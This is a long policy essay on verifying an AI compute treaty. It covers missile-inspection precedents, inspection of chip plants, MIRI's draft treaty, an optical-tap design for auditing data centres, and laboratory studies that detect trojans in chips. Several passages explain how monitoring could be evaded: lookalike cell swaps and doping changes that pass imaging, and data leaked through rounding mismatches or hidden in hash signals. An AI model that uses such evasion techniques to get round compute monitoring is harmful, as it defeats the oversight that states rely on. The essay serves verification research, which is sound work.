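According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired. By then the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range nuclear weapons, had its own resident monitors. It provided for continuous monitoring at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States.

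START's inspectors had the right to confirm the number of declared items and, where applicable, their type and version. The negotiators also carefully limited what inspectors could see. When a declared missile left a monitored plant, the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* let the monitors view and measure it at points that an escort from the host country chose, but did not let them inspect it further.

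The rules for counting warheads were more detailed. In the text posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. The inspectors had 15 minutes to look, from a place up to five metres away that the escort chose. They could use a radiation detector on cruise missiles declared to be non-nuclear. They had no right to watch the host remove such a missile from its container, but the host had to remove it in a way that gave them confidence it was the same missile. The two sides were thus able to agree on a small custody procedure.

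New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, provided for short visits to bases but no resident monitors at missile plants. In 2022 Russia suspended even the visits. Ritter (2022), who was among the first inspectors at Votkinsk, reports Moscow's complaint that the United States was keeping Russian inspectors out while demanding access for its own. Chip inspectors could lose their access in the same way. The chips they had already certified might still be trusted if custody in the data centres remained unbroken, but nobody could vouch for chips made after the inspectors left.

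### How inspectors might certify a run of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors enter chip plants, install cameras, interview employees and audit the inventory. The inspectors would check that each plant has the capacity it declares, that it makes and ships nothing outside the agreement, and that it builds the agreed mechanisms into its chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so an inspectorate could plausibly cover them all.

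For treaty mechanisms on the chips themselves, international inspectors might also have to evaluate the chip designs and then confirm that a small random sample of finished chips matches them. Many such tests may be necessary over the course of a chip's development.

They rate inspection and continuous monitoring of chip plants as highly feasible within a year, meaning only that they know of no major technological hurdle. Their estimates assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say they have low confidence in most of them. The rating also covers tasks of very different difficulty. An inspector can use cameras and ledgers to check a plant's capacity and shipments, but not the circuits in its chips.

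Scher and Thiergart are more cautious in their estimates for security hardware. They give a secure processor that monitors an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure a rating of "medium" and two to five years, and they list designing and verifying the processor among the main difficulties. If states need new AI chips with better security, Scher and Thiergart expect at least two years of extra development, including the time to build mutual trust that nobody has planted a backdoor.

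According to Baker and colleagues, states would have to disclose a design, verify that the hardware follows it, search the design for weaknesses and deal with any they find. To verify the hardware, they suggest destructive inspection of a random sample of chips, oversight of manufacture, or both. They mark both methods as technically challenging or ambitious. To search the design for weaknesses, they suggest attacks by friendly experts, ordinary test cases and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. They mark most of these the same way.

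To check a layout against the chip's code, inspectors could rerun the design software and compare the results. But according to a footnote in the paper, modern design software may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores to design a single chip, and it can produce a different layout each time.

The two papers seem to disagree about how hard plant inspection is mostly because they are rating different things. Scher and Thiergart's most confident rating is for getting inspectors and cameras into the plant, while the stars in Baker and colleagues' table are for finding out what is in the chips.

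Suppose the treaty partners order 10,000 of the separate guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie would put beside AI chips. At 500 processors per wafer, the run is 20 wafers. Before production starts, experts from both states agree on a reference layout. Inspectors compare the masks with this layout and lock them away when the foundry isn't using them. They register each wafer and follow it through the plant. They then pick finished dies at random, without telling the foundry in advance which ones, and a laboratory opens them. The remaining chips stay under seal until the results arrive, then travel to the data centres in sealed crates.

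Wafers move through a modern plant in closed carriers and are processed inside closed machines, so nobody on the factory floor, including an inspector, can watch the circuits take shape. But inspectors could control which masks go into the machines. That would make selective tampering harder, because a cheat would need to bring in a second set of masks and use it unnoticed. A laboratory that received samples by post could not control the masks or be sure that the samples came from the same run as the chips in use.

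Resident inspectors could also interview employees. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to the mask of an existing chip. The software requires approvals, several people sign off, and testers look for physical anomalies. A lone saboteur would have trouble getting a change past these checks, unless it was made earlier, in a layout file that everyone then approved in good faith, as in the attack Dorschel and colleagues describe. A government could order all the employees involved to approve the change, but it would then have to rely on every one of them to keep it secret, including in interviews with the inspectors.

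This seems to me the most persuasive part of the optimists' case. Watching production reduces the number of ways a chip could have been tampered with and provides a sample worth examining. It cannot show that a chip is untampered, so the certificate would still depend on how good the laboratory is and how many chips it opens.

### Secrets that inspectors would see

Missile inspectors stayed outside the fence, and the host still restricted their movements. A nurse who worked at Votkinsk from 1991 described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They had to ask permission 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, often did not get it, and always had an escort. At Magna, plant security was a major concern even though the Soviet inspectors saw little more than departing vehicles. The same history calls the right to monitor a private industrial plant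 "extraordinary", and every Hercules employee received training in security precautions.

Chip inspectors would ask for far more. They would need the layout, which is a design company's most valuable asset, and to follow production they would have to learn a good deal about the manufacturing process, which is the foundry's. Most foundries also make chips in the same building for many customers, who have signed no treaty. If the inspectors came from a rival state that wanted its own advanced chip industry, the visit would look like industrial espionage under diplomatic cover.

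Disclosure could also weaken the treaty chip. Baker and colleagues point out that publishing the details of a verification mechanism lets experts test it, but also lets cheats study it. They lean towards opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others secret. Secret details are awkward in a treaty chip because the other side has to take them on trust.

Baker and colleagues offer the companies some consolation. Customers may have more confidence in a product that outsiders have examined, and thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips. I doubt a chip company would find the second point very comforting, but it does suggest that the company would lose less from a controlled disclosure than it would if its designs were still completely secret.

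### Ways to limit the access, and their price

A foundry could make treaty chips in a separate building, or on a separate line, where inspectors would not see other customers' products. Baker and colleagues list a foundry that the inspecting state trusts as one way to avoid the need for disclosure, and mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible model. But a national programme reassures only one side. China would distrust chips from a plant that the Pentagon had approved, so the plant would have to be open to inspectors from both China and the United States.

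The plant that makes the monitoring devices would also have to be large. Baker and colleagues expect states to need millions of devices if every AI chip in a data centre is to have its own. Building such a plant takes years and a great deal of money, and the host country could block access to it in a crisis. At Votkinsk and Magna, nobody had to build a new factory for the inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart note that a secure processor beside an AI chip could be much slower than the AI chip. It could therefore be simpler, easier to secure and quicker to produce in quantity. They think a device that only proves a chip's location would take one or two years to develop, and about another year to produce in sufficient numbers and fit to existing chips. A slow processor can be made with an older manufacturing process, and a foundry reveals fewer secrets by showing inspectors a process that its competitors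 mastered long ago. The circuits would also be larger, which should make them easier to photograph.

States lose a close view of the AI chip. The connections between AI chips carry data at around a terabyte per second, and engineers would have to replace or modify some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the data centre to tap them. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and easier to tap, but a device there would capture less of what the chips are doing. Even at that speed, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the device would have to sample the data or analyse it as it passed.

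Inspectors could examine only the part of the chip that performs the functions the treaty relies on. This part, called a hardware security module, handles only keys and other security functions. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only this module to save time, which would also keep the rest of the design private. Security experts they interviewed often favoured such modules because a small, single-purpose circuit is easier to protect.

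Leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, do not have a dedicated security module. Nvidia's chips instead use a processor with broader duties, so a chip company would first have to change its design. Inspectors would then have to examine some of the circuits around the module to make sure that it is properly connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. A trojan in the unexamined part of the chip could still feed the module false information, or leak a model without involving the module. Even an untampered module may not be secure. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they had got hold of.

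**Limited disclosure.** Scher and Thiergart would let a small group of experts from each country examine the designs under strict information security. This is probably the easiest reply to implement, and the host could accompany the experts everywhere, as hosts have done with nuclear inspectors for decades. But a good chip engineer will remember a clever circuit, and searching people as they leave can't prevent that.

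States could have a computer, rather than people, compare the images with the layout and report only whether they match. Baker and colleagues also discuss using AI auditors to check AI workloads. These auditors can investigate as a human would, and the host can wipe their memory afterwards. The same idea might work for chip layouts. Either way, states could certify the chips only if both sides already trusted the computer doing the comparison, and Baker and colleagues concede that confidentiality technology is only as secure as the equipment it runs on.

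START managed limited disclosure without any such machine, but chips are harder. The host could cover its warheads because inspectors only needed to count them, and they could do that with the covers on. Any covered area of a chip could hide a trojan, so the inspected state can give full assurance about the design only if it hides none of it, and the more it hides, the weaker the assurance.

These problems are much more serious for some chips than for others. For a leading commercial AI chip, the access objection is close to decisive, because the layout and the process are both worth stealing, the design has no separate security module, and the owner has strong reasons to refuse. The objection is much weaker for a small guarantee processor that rival states have designed together. They already know the layout, and if a foundry makes the processor with an older process on a dedicated line,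 inspectors can watch without learning much of value. I think this is the version of the proposal that has a chance. Its certificate would cover only the small processor, however. States would still have to decide how far to trust that processor's reports about the much larger, unopened chip beside it.

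## The view that a treaty should not depend on chips both sides trust

Rival states could also write a treaty that works even if neither trusts the other's chips. The treaty could track only how many AI chips exist and where they are. Or each state could monitor the chips' work from outside, relying only on devices it made itself. Neither approach relies on mechanisms inside the AI chips, and as Scher and Thiergart note, checking chips for tampering matters only if they contain mechanisms that someone could tamper with. A state that imports chips may still fear a backdoor, as China did with the H20, but it has that problem with or without a treaty.

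This view is appealing in large part because the alternative is immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating that put on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes existed. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in AI chips, but the paper considers it the weakest against an adversary because engineers designed those counters for debugging.

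### A treaty about quantities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its article on chip production, inspectors would follow AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

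Another article requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Each state must submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which guards against false claims that chips have been scrapped.

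The draft cites the INF Treaty and the IAEA as precedents. They apply best to counting what leaves a plant, because inspectors then have to certify only the number and type of chips. The draft acknowledges that a chip's function is hard to judge from outside. But today's AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so distinguishing them from other chips is much easier than finding a trojan.

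The concentrated supply chain also makes chips easier to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. China's emerging domestic industry is an exception to this concentration. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in 2026, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because the supply chain is concentrated and many data centres do not train AI. It adds that inspectors could start counting chips in person almost immediately.

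Governments could try some of these methods before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that export authorities ask buyers, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who has secretly resold those chips cannot return them. The paper describes this as relatively invasive, but the authorities would not have to trust any data from the chips themselves.

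Chips that left the plants before the inspectors arrived are harder to count. In its draft, MIRI estimates that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI is unsure about 1,000, and thinks that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chip use are only as effective as their coverage of the total stock, and leaves the size of that coverage to other work.

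### What a count leaves open

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a correct count does not show whether a data centre is training models or only running them. The draft treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. According to the draft, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that total, which is why it allows small unmonitored clusters. At the same efficiency, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours. Counting therefore limits what a state can do with undeclared chips but provides very little information about how it uses declared ones.

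States could respond by switching the chips off, destroying them or halting production, and inspectors could verify any of these without looking inside a chip. In its draft, MIRI prefers to keep chips running under supervision so that people don't lose their benefits. It suggests, for example, connecting chips with slow cables, which an inspector can check. Training by the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. But MIRI also warns that indirect methods like this are hard to make robust, especially as developers get better at spreading training over distant machines.

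A treaty that only counts chips can cap the world's computing power or enforce a shutdown. But to allow some uses of a chip and forbid others, states need evidence of what the chip is doing.

### Six sources of evidence about chip use

Baker and colleagues compare six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover a whole agreement by itself. They suggest using several together, so that one can catch what another misses.

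| Layer | What it involves | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | AI chips record their own work | Clearest view of that work | Untrusted suppliers; flaws may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips or servers | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, and the analysis needs trusted computers |
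| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | May work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

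The three layers that rely on people could be ready first. They also protect the technical layers, since employees might reveal tampering with them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over engineering work.

They think that, among the technical layers, security is easier to achieve outside the AI chip. An on-chip mechanism uses the same chip to do the work and to report on it, so designers must trade security against speed. If the mechanism turns out to be flawed, the owner may need a new chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate monitoring device does not need to be fast, and the inspecting state can choose its suppliers.

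The inspecting state gains more if it also runs the equipment. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" that the inspecting state would supply, guard and operate, and use to analyse the other side's records. The inspected state would control the surrounding space and what information leaves it. Even if the cluster needs the same AI chips as the inspected data centre, the inspecting state can pair them with processors and network chips from its own suppliers. It can also check the AI chips' results against those of other hardware, and replace a few flawed parts instead of millions.

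Baker and colleagues still expect both sides to vet the monitoring devices, ideally using a shared open design, so their version depends a good deal on hardware that both sides trust.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), similarly estimate that off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new on-chip features would take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips. They would analyse the records in a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together, which also leaves the parties with shared computers that they all have to trust.

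### Letting each side rely on its own devices

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft posted online for criticism, AI verification researcher Naci Cankaya proposes a way to do without shared computers. Cankaya urges the field to give low priority to processors that two rival states can both trust, citing three decades in which nuclear arms-control researchers failed to build such electronics, except for extremely simple chips.

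In Cankaya's design, a group of AI servers can communicate with the outside world only through a few monitored optical fibres. Checking their work then takes six steps:

1. **Copying the traffic.** A network tap supplied by the inspecting state copies everything that passes through a fibre, including users' requests and the model's answers. The tap has simple, fixed circuits and does not interpret what it copies.
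2. **Sending signed hashes.** The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data, but that does not reveal them. It adds a digital signature and sends the hash to the inspecting state. The inspected state keeps the data.
3. **Checking the tap.** The inspected state receives a copy of the tap's outgoing signal. It calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
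4. **Making a random challenge.** Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected state has to bring the matching data into a sealed auditing room on its own premises and declare what work they came from. If the data are missing or give a different hash, it has failed the challenge.
5. **Running the work again.** The auditing room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the hashes, repeats the declared computation and looks for anything the treaty forbids.
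6. **Comparing the outputs.** A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If they find no problem, it may contain nothing more than the hashes they checked. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two states investigate.

Each state therefore has to trust its own cluster but not the other's. The parts that both have to trust are optical and contain no logic. A basic splitter, which copies a signal, is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. For a one-way link, one end can have a laser and no receiver, and the other a receiver and no laser. If inspectors need to take a part to a laboratory and destroy it, technicians can replace it.

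The two states must also ensure that no hidden message travels with the hashes. The inspected state's equipment receives each signal and sends out a fresh copy, which removes anything hidden in the original's timing or shape. A second splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the hashes are unchanged. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to the random numbers that network messages need. Each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither state can choose the result. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

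Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the auditors tolerate small mismatches, a dishonest operator can hide some data in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

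*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that auditors can reproduce a model's output exactly without the same hardware, by using software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic. The operator must have recorded details such as the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips can require about 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, which would make it practical only on a very small scale. Cankaya replies that nobody has yet optimised the software, and that auditors need to repeat only a sample. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is. Auditors can also check the same record again, which is not possible with a chip that has been opened.

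Inspectors could also use an untrusted AI chip of the kind originally used. They would give it the inputs but not the answer the inspected state had declared, then compare its answer with the declared one on a small device they trust. The chip would have to do the calculation because it would not have the declared answer to copy.

### Guarding the building instead of the chip

Cankaya's design resembles portal monitoring, with data in place of missiles. It works only if the servers have no other way to communicate, so inspectors have to guard the whole building. They need to know who enters and which devices each visitor touches, watch the cabling and the outer perimeter, and measure radio and sound emissions. Cankaya and colleagues say that they do not solve this problem and that their architecture depends on a solution.

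Inspectors have long experience with guards, seals and cameras, and less with trojans. Cankaya also argues that the barrier need not be perfect, because a cheat cannot get much out of a large hidden computation if secret communication is held below about a kilobit per second. This argument works well for stolen models but less well for short results, since even a slow leak can carry a decision or a password. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway needs other checks for such cases. The enclosures are also a practical obstacle, because a treaty might require high-security power filters for every large data centre, and manufacturers currently assemble these largely by hand and in small numbers.

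The inspected state would have to let its rival's tap read unencrypted traffic and its rival's computers process its models in the auditing room. The Soviet Union took 22 months to accept a working X-ray machine at Votkinsk, and that machine revealed much less. Cankaya replies that the inspected state sees every output before it leaves, and that the auditing room may need only three racks of servers, few enough to guard with extreme care. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter, so the room would need that level of protection.

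The inspected state could avoid most of this exposure with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they require less computation. In one demonstration, proving a single pass of about 2,000 words or word fragments through a medium-sized model took more than 13 minutes on a powerful chip.

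Nobody has built the traffic-cleaning device with fixed circuits that the design calls for. Cankaya says it is still an open question how to install the taps securely, how to power them and how to raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They reply that other engineers have already built traffic cleaners that run at the higher speed, and stock exchanges use network taps every day. That makes the separate parts credible, but nobody has tested the whole system against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues say that many questions about the cost, difficulty and timing of such a scheme remain unanswered.

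One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact re-computation would force operators to freeze or rebuild much of their software, which would encourage them to move serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that software for running finished models usually gives identical results under identical conditions. The reader agreed but still held that training is harder. Cankaya would probably start with finished models and audit newly trained ones afterwards. This is a serious limitation for a treaty like MIRI's, whose main purpose is to stop large training runs before they finish.

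The same reader raised the problem of false alarms. Cankaya would use AI programs to judge whether a piece of work breaks the rules, and these programs will sometimes flag honest work. If this happens often, the inspecting state may start to dismiss real violations as errors. Cankaya wants the two states to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm but does not propose a procedure in the draft.

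The design also favours states that can make their own electronics. Cankaya would have each state distrust any processor it did not manufacture and assemble at home. The United States and China could meet this standard for simple devices, which do not need the most advanced factories. Most other countries could not, and would have to decide whose cluster to trust.

Another reader pointed out that taps are no use in a data centre the inspecting state does not know about, so the two sides would still need chip tracking that both trust. Cankaya agreed, calling this a very important problem that the draft leaves aside, and said it seems more political than technical. So a treaty based on this design would still need inspectors at the chip plants to count what leaves. MIRI's draft already combines the two approaches, since it lists repeating declared computations as one way to check the chips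 its inspectors have counted.

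## Whether a laboratory can tell a tampered chip from an honest one

A treaty that relies on treaty chips, rather than on optical taps and each side's own computers, requires someone to open a few of the chips and check what is inside. Researchers have done this with real chips and published both what they found and what they missed.

A good laboratory can find nearly every added or swapped cell in chips made with the technology of about 2010, as long as the designers avoided cells that look alike. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on the much finer circuits of current AI chips. Whatever the size of the circuits, states need other methods to find out whether the layout itself was honest.

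### Taking a chip apart

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished chips. An inspection with a reference layout needs only some of the steps they describe, plus a comparison at the end:

1. **Removing the casing.** Most casings are plastic, and technicians dissolve them with acid.
2. **Removing layers.** Technicians etch or polish the surface, or bombard it with ions, until they reach the layer they want. They have to keep the surface flat and stop in time, because going too far damages the next layer. They often cut through one chip beforehand to see how thick each layer is.
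3. **Taking pictures.** An electron microscope can see only a tiny part of the chip at once, so it takes thousands of overlapping pictures, which software joins together.
4. **Aligning the pictures.** Software lays the joined picture over the reference layout and corrects for rotation and distortion, so that each cell lines up with its drawing.
5. **Comparing cells.** Software cuts out the picture of each cell and checks whether it looks like the type of cell the layout specifies.
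6. **Reviewing alarms.** People look at every cell that the software flagged and decide whether it shows a real change, damage or dust.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented public test. A chip's cells lie at the bottom, beneath the wiring, so the researchers removed the silicon from the back and photographed only the lowest layers. This is a relatively cheap way to see every cell, but it would miss a change made only in the upper wiring.

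To check the wiring too, a laboratory has to photograph every layer. A 2021 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis describes how engineers can turn these pictures back into a layout and subtract the original design from it. In its example, the difference was patterns the foundry had added to fill empty areas. Foundries do this for ordinary manufacturing reasons, so states would need to agree beforehand which additions are legitimate, or untampered chips would fail the inspection.

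### Forty changes in four chips

Puschner and colleagues examined chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. Chip makers label each generation with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means finer circuits. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips during doctoral research and had a foundry make them, so the team had both the chips and the design files.

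Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos therefore altered the design files, which created the same kind of mismatch. Each file received ten changes at random positions. Four imitated an added cell and six imitated a replaced one. Other members of the team then compared the chips with the altered files, without knowing what to look for or where. The authors' slides give these results:

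| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take pictures | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Time to compare | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

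Added cells are easy to find because they have to go in the gaps between working cells, where there are normally only filler cells, which do nothing. Unlike filler cells, working cells have vias, small vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots in the pictures, so the software only had to look for dots where there should be none. Replaced cells are harder to find because the software has to tell one pattern of dots from another.

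All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. Six replaced cells are too few for a reliable miss rate, but this is the most worrying result in the table because every current AI chip has finer circuits.

There were 517 false alarms in 3.41 million cells, or about one in 6,600. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. A few people could probably check 517 pictures in a day or two. But at the 28 nm chip's rate, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 alarms, and tired reviewers might dismiss a real change as a false alarm.

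The laboratory itself would not be a large expense for a treaty body. Walendy, e7p and Becker write in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that photographing chips requires advanced equipment, but ordinary computers can analyse the pictures. Karadağ and colleagues estimate that the equipment for preparing and photographing samples costs millions of dollars. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect that a clean room and microscopes built for photographing chips would improve the detection rate.

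### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same pictures to find out why the software had missed those three cells. A better microscope would help if the pictures were poor, but it might not if the cells looked alike.

They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To get a clean pattern, they overlaid 50 pictures of cells of the same type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so that dust in one picture did not matter. They then scored how similar two types are:

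similarity = matching via positions ÷ all via positions in the two cells

Two cells with 16 via positions between them, of which 12 match, score 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical.

Their software flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. In the original test it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier software had missed. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. According to the paper's text, three of the four chips improved, but its table shows improvement on only two. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together, since they tend to fail on different pictures.

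Finding all 24 changes is less reassuring than it sounds, because Moos had placed them at random, and a real saboteur would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. They found pairs that look the same or nearly the same in each of the four chips' cell libraries. Five pairs in the 28 nm library have identical via patterns, as does one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library had a similarity score of 0.97.

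Most of these lookalikes are logical opposites. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and its twin turns a 1 into a 0. When the researchers tested swaps between cells with identical patterns, their software usually failed to detect them. The trojan they designed for the Ibex processor needed only two such swaps in its 28 nm version. They never manufactured it, but an inspector with pictures of this kind would almost certainly have passed the chip.

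The cells themselves are alike, so a sharper microscope would not solve this problem. Average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm one. Dorschel and colleagues expect similarity to keep rising as circuits shrink. This is plausible because finer circuits need more regular patterns, but the team had only one 28 nm library to judge by.

Designers can remedy this by telling their software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. A saboteur can still insert one of the banned cells, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28 nm design by banning the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs. The chip became 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power, and its timing got 0.047% worse.

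Some of the remaining pairs differ by a single via, so inspectors would still need good pictures. The designers of a treaty chip could ban those cells too, or choose a library with fewer lookalikes. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to give every type of cell its own via pattern. An ordinary chip company has little reason to insist on this, but states ordering a chip that others must be able to inspect could require it in the contract.

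### What a foundry under orders could change

Both imaging studies assume that the original layout is clean. Dorschel and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only replace a cell with another from the same library. They chose this attack partly because a single employee could carry it out. They concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control over production.

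Rival states worry about something close to that attacker, because a government can order a foundry to change its process. The strong results from the imaging studies therefore apply better to a rogue employee or an intruder than to a plant whose own government wants to cheat.

Doping is the clearest example of a change that these pictures would not show. Foundries dope silicon by adding tiny amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. A foundry can change what a cell does by altering the doping of a few transistors, and every shape in the picture would still match the layout.

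Dorschel and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers adjusted an electron microscope so that differently doped areas appeared in different shades. This could also distinguish some of the lookalike cells. But they expect images of that quality to be expensive and difficult to get across a whole chip, so they suggest the method only as an extra check where the stakes justify the cost. A treaty laboratory might use it on the few parts of a chip that hold keys or sign reports. Resident inspectors who control the masks would also make a selective change harder, because the masks determine where the doping goes.

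### From 28 nm to current AI chips

One way to reduce the burden on the laboratory would be to leave no space on the chip where a saboteur could add circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this idea on 7 nm layouts. Four teams, totalling 23 designers, tried to pack six cryptographic circuits so tightly that nobody could add anything to them. The organisers banned filler cells because an attacker can remove them and use the space. Three attackers then tried to insert 36 trojans.

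The designers made the attackers' work much harder but did not stop them. With their most aggressive method, the attackers got every trojan into every protected layout. But most of the results broke manufacturing or timing rules, so a foundry would probably have noticed a problem. After the contest, the attackers improved their software and tried again on the layouts of the best three teams. Out of 108 attempts, the number that broke no rules rose from 1 to 18, and half of the 18 were in the winning team's layouts. Each attempt took only tens of minutes, and an attacker with more time could repair some of the remaining violations by hand.

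The contest took place on computers, using an academic imitation of a commercial 7 nm process. Nobody made a chip or looked for the trojans under a microscope. The contest therefore shows that designers cannot rely on tight packing, but not whether a laboratory would find what the attackers added. Puschner and colleagues found every added cell at 28 nm and above, but Knechtel and colleagues warn that such inspection gets harder with each new generation.

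Part of the difficulty is the time imaging takes. To make out the smallest features on a 14 nm chip, the microscope has to record a point for every nanometre. Electronic Device Failure Analysis estimated that imaging one square millimetre of a single layer would take a little over 29 days and fill 1.25 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 is made with a finer process and covers about 800 square millimetres. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 60 years to image one of its layers. A laboratory could use many microscopes, or faster ones, but it would also need to keep the chip's surface flat and clean over an area hundreds of times larger than those in the 2023 study.

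Laboratories also have very little public research to build on. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with the type of transistor that manufacturers introduced around 2012, and none on its successor, which has been in production since about 2022. They conclude that nobody can properly verify current generations of chips. Software trained on one chip often fails on another, and people have to correct its mistakes by hand. Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main results of 30 published tools and datasets, and succeeded with only seven.

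The survey covers public, peer-reviewed research, but most practical work happens in government agencies and specialised firms, and some of them may be well ahead of the published research. That would help a state that only wanted to check chips for itself, but it would help a treaty less, because an agency is unlikely to show a secret method to a rival, and the rival is unlikely to accept a verdict it cannot check.

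A 2023 result on about one square millimetre of 28 nm circuits is poor evidence that anyone can inspect a leading AI chip, though none of this shows that such an inspection is impossible. The results are much more useful for a small guarantee processor. One microscope working at the speed of the 2023 study would need about 16 days to photograph the cells of a 28 nm processor with an area of ten square millimetres. A treaty body could accept that, although checking the wiring as well would take longer.

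### Looking at every chip without opening it

A laboratory that could see inside a chip without destroying it could check every unit, including those that go into data centres. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors that outsiders can verify, describes non-destructive X-ray methods as promising but still at an early stage.

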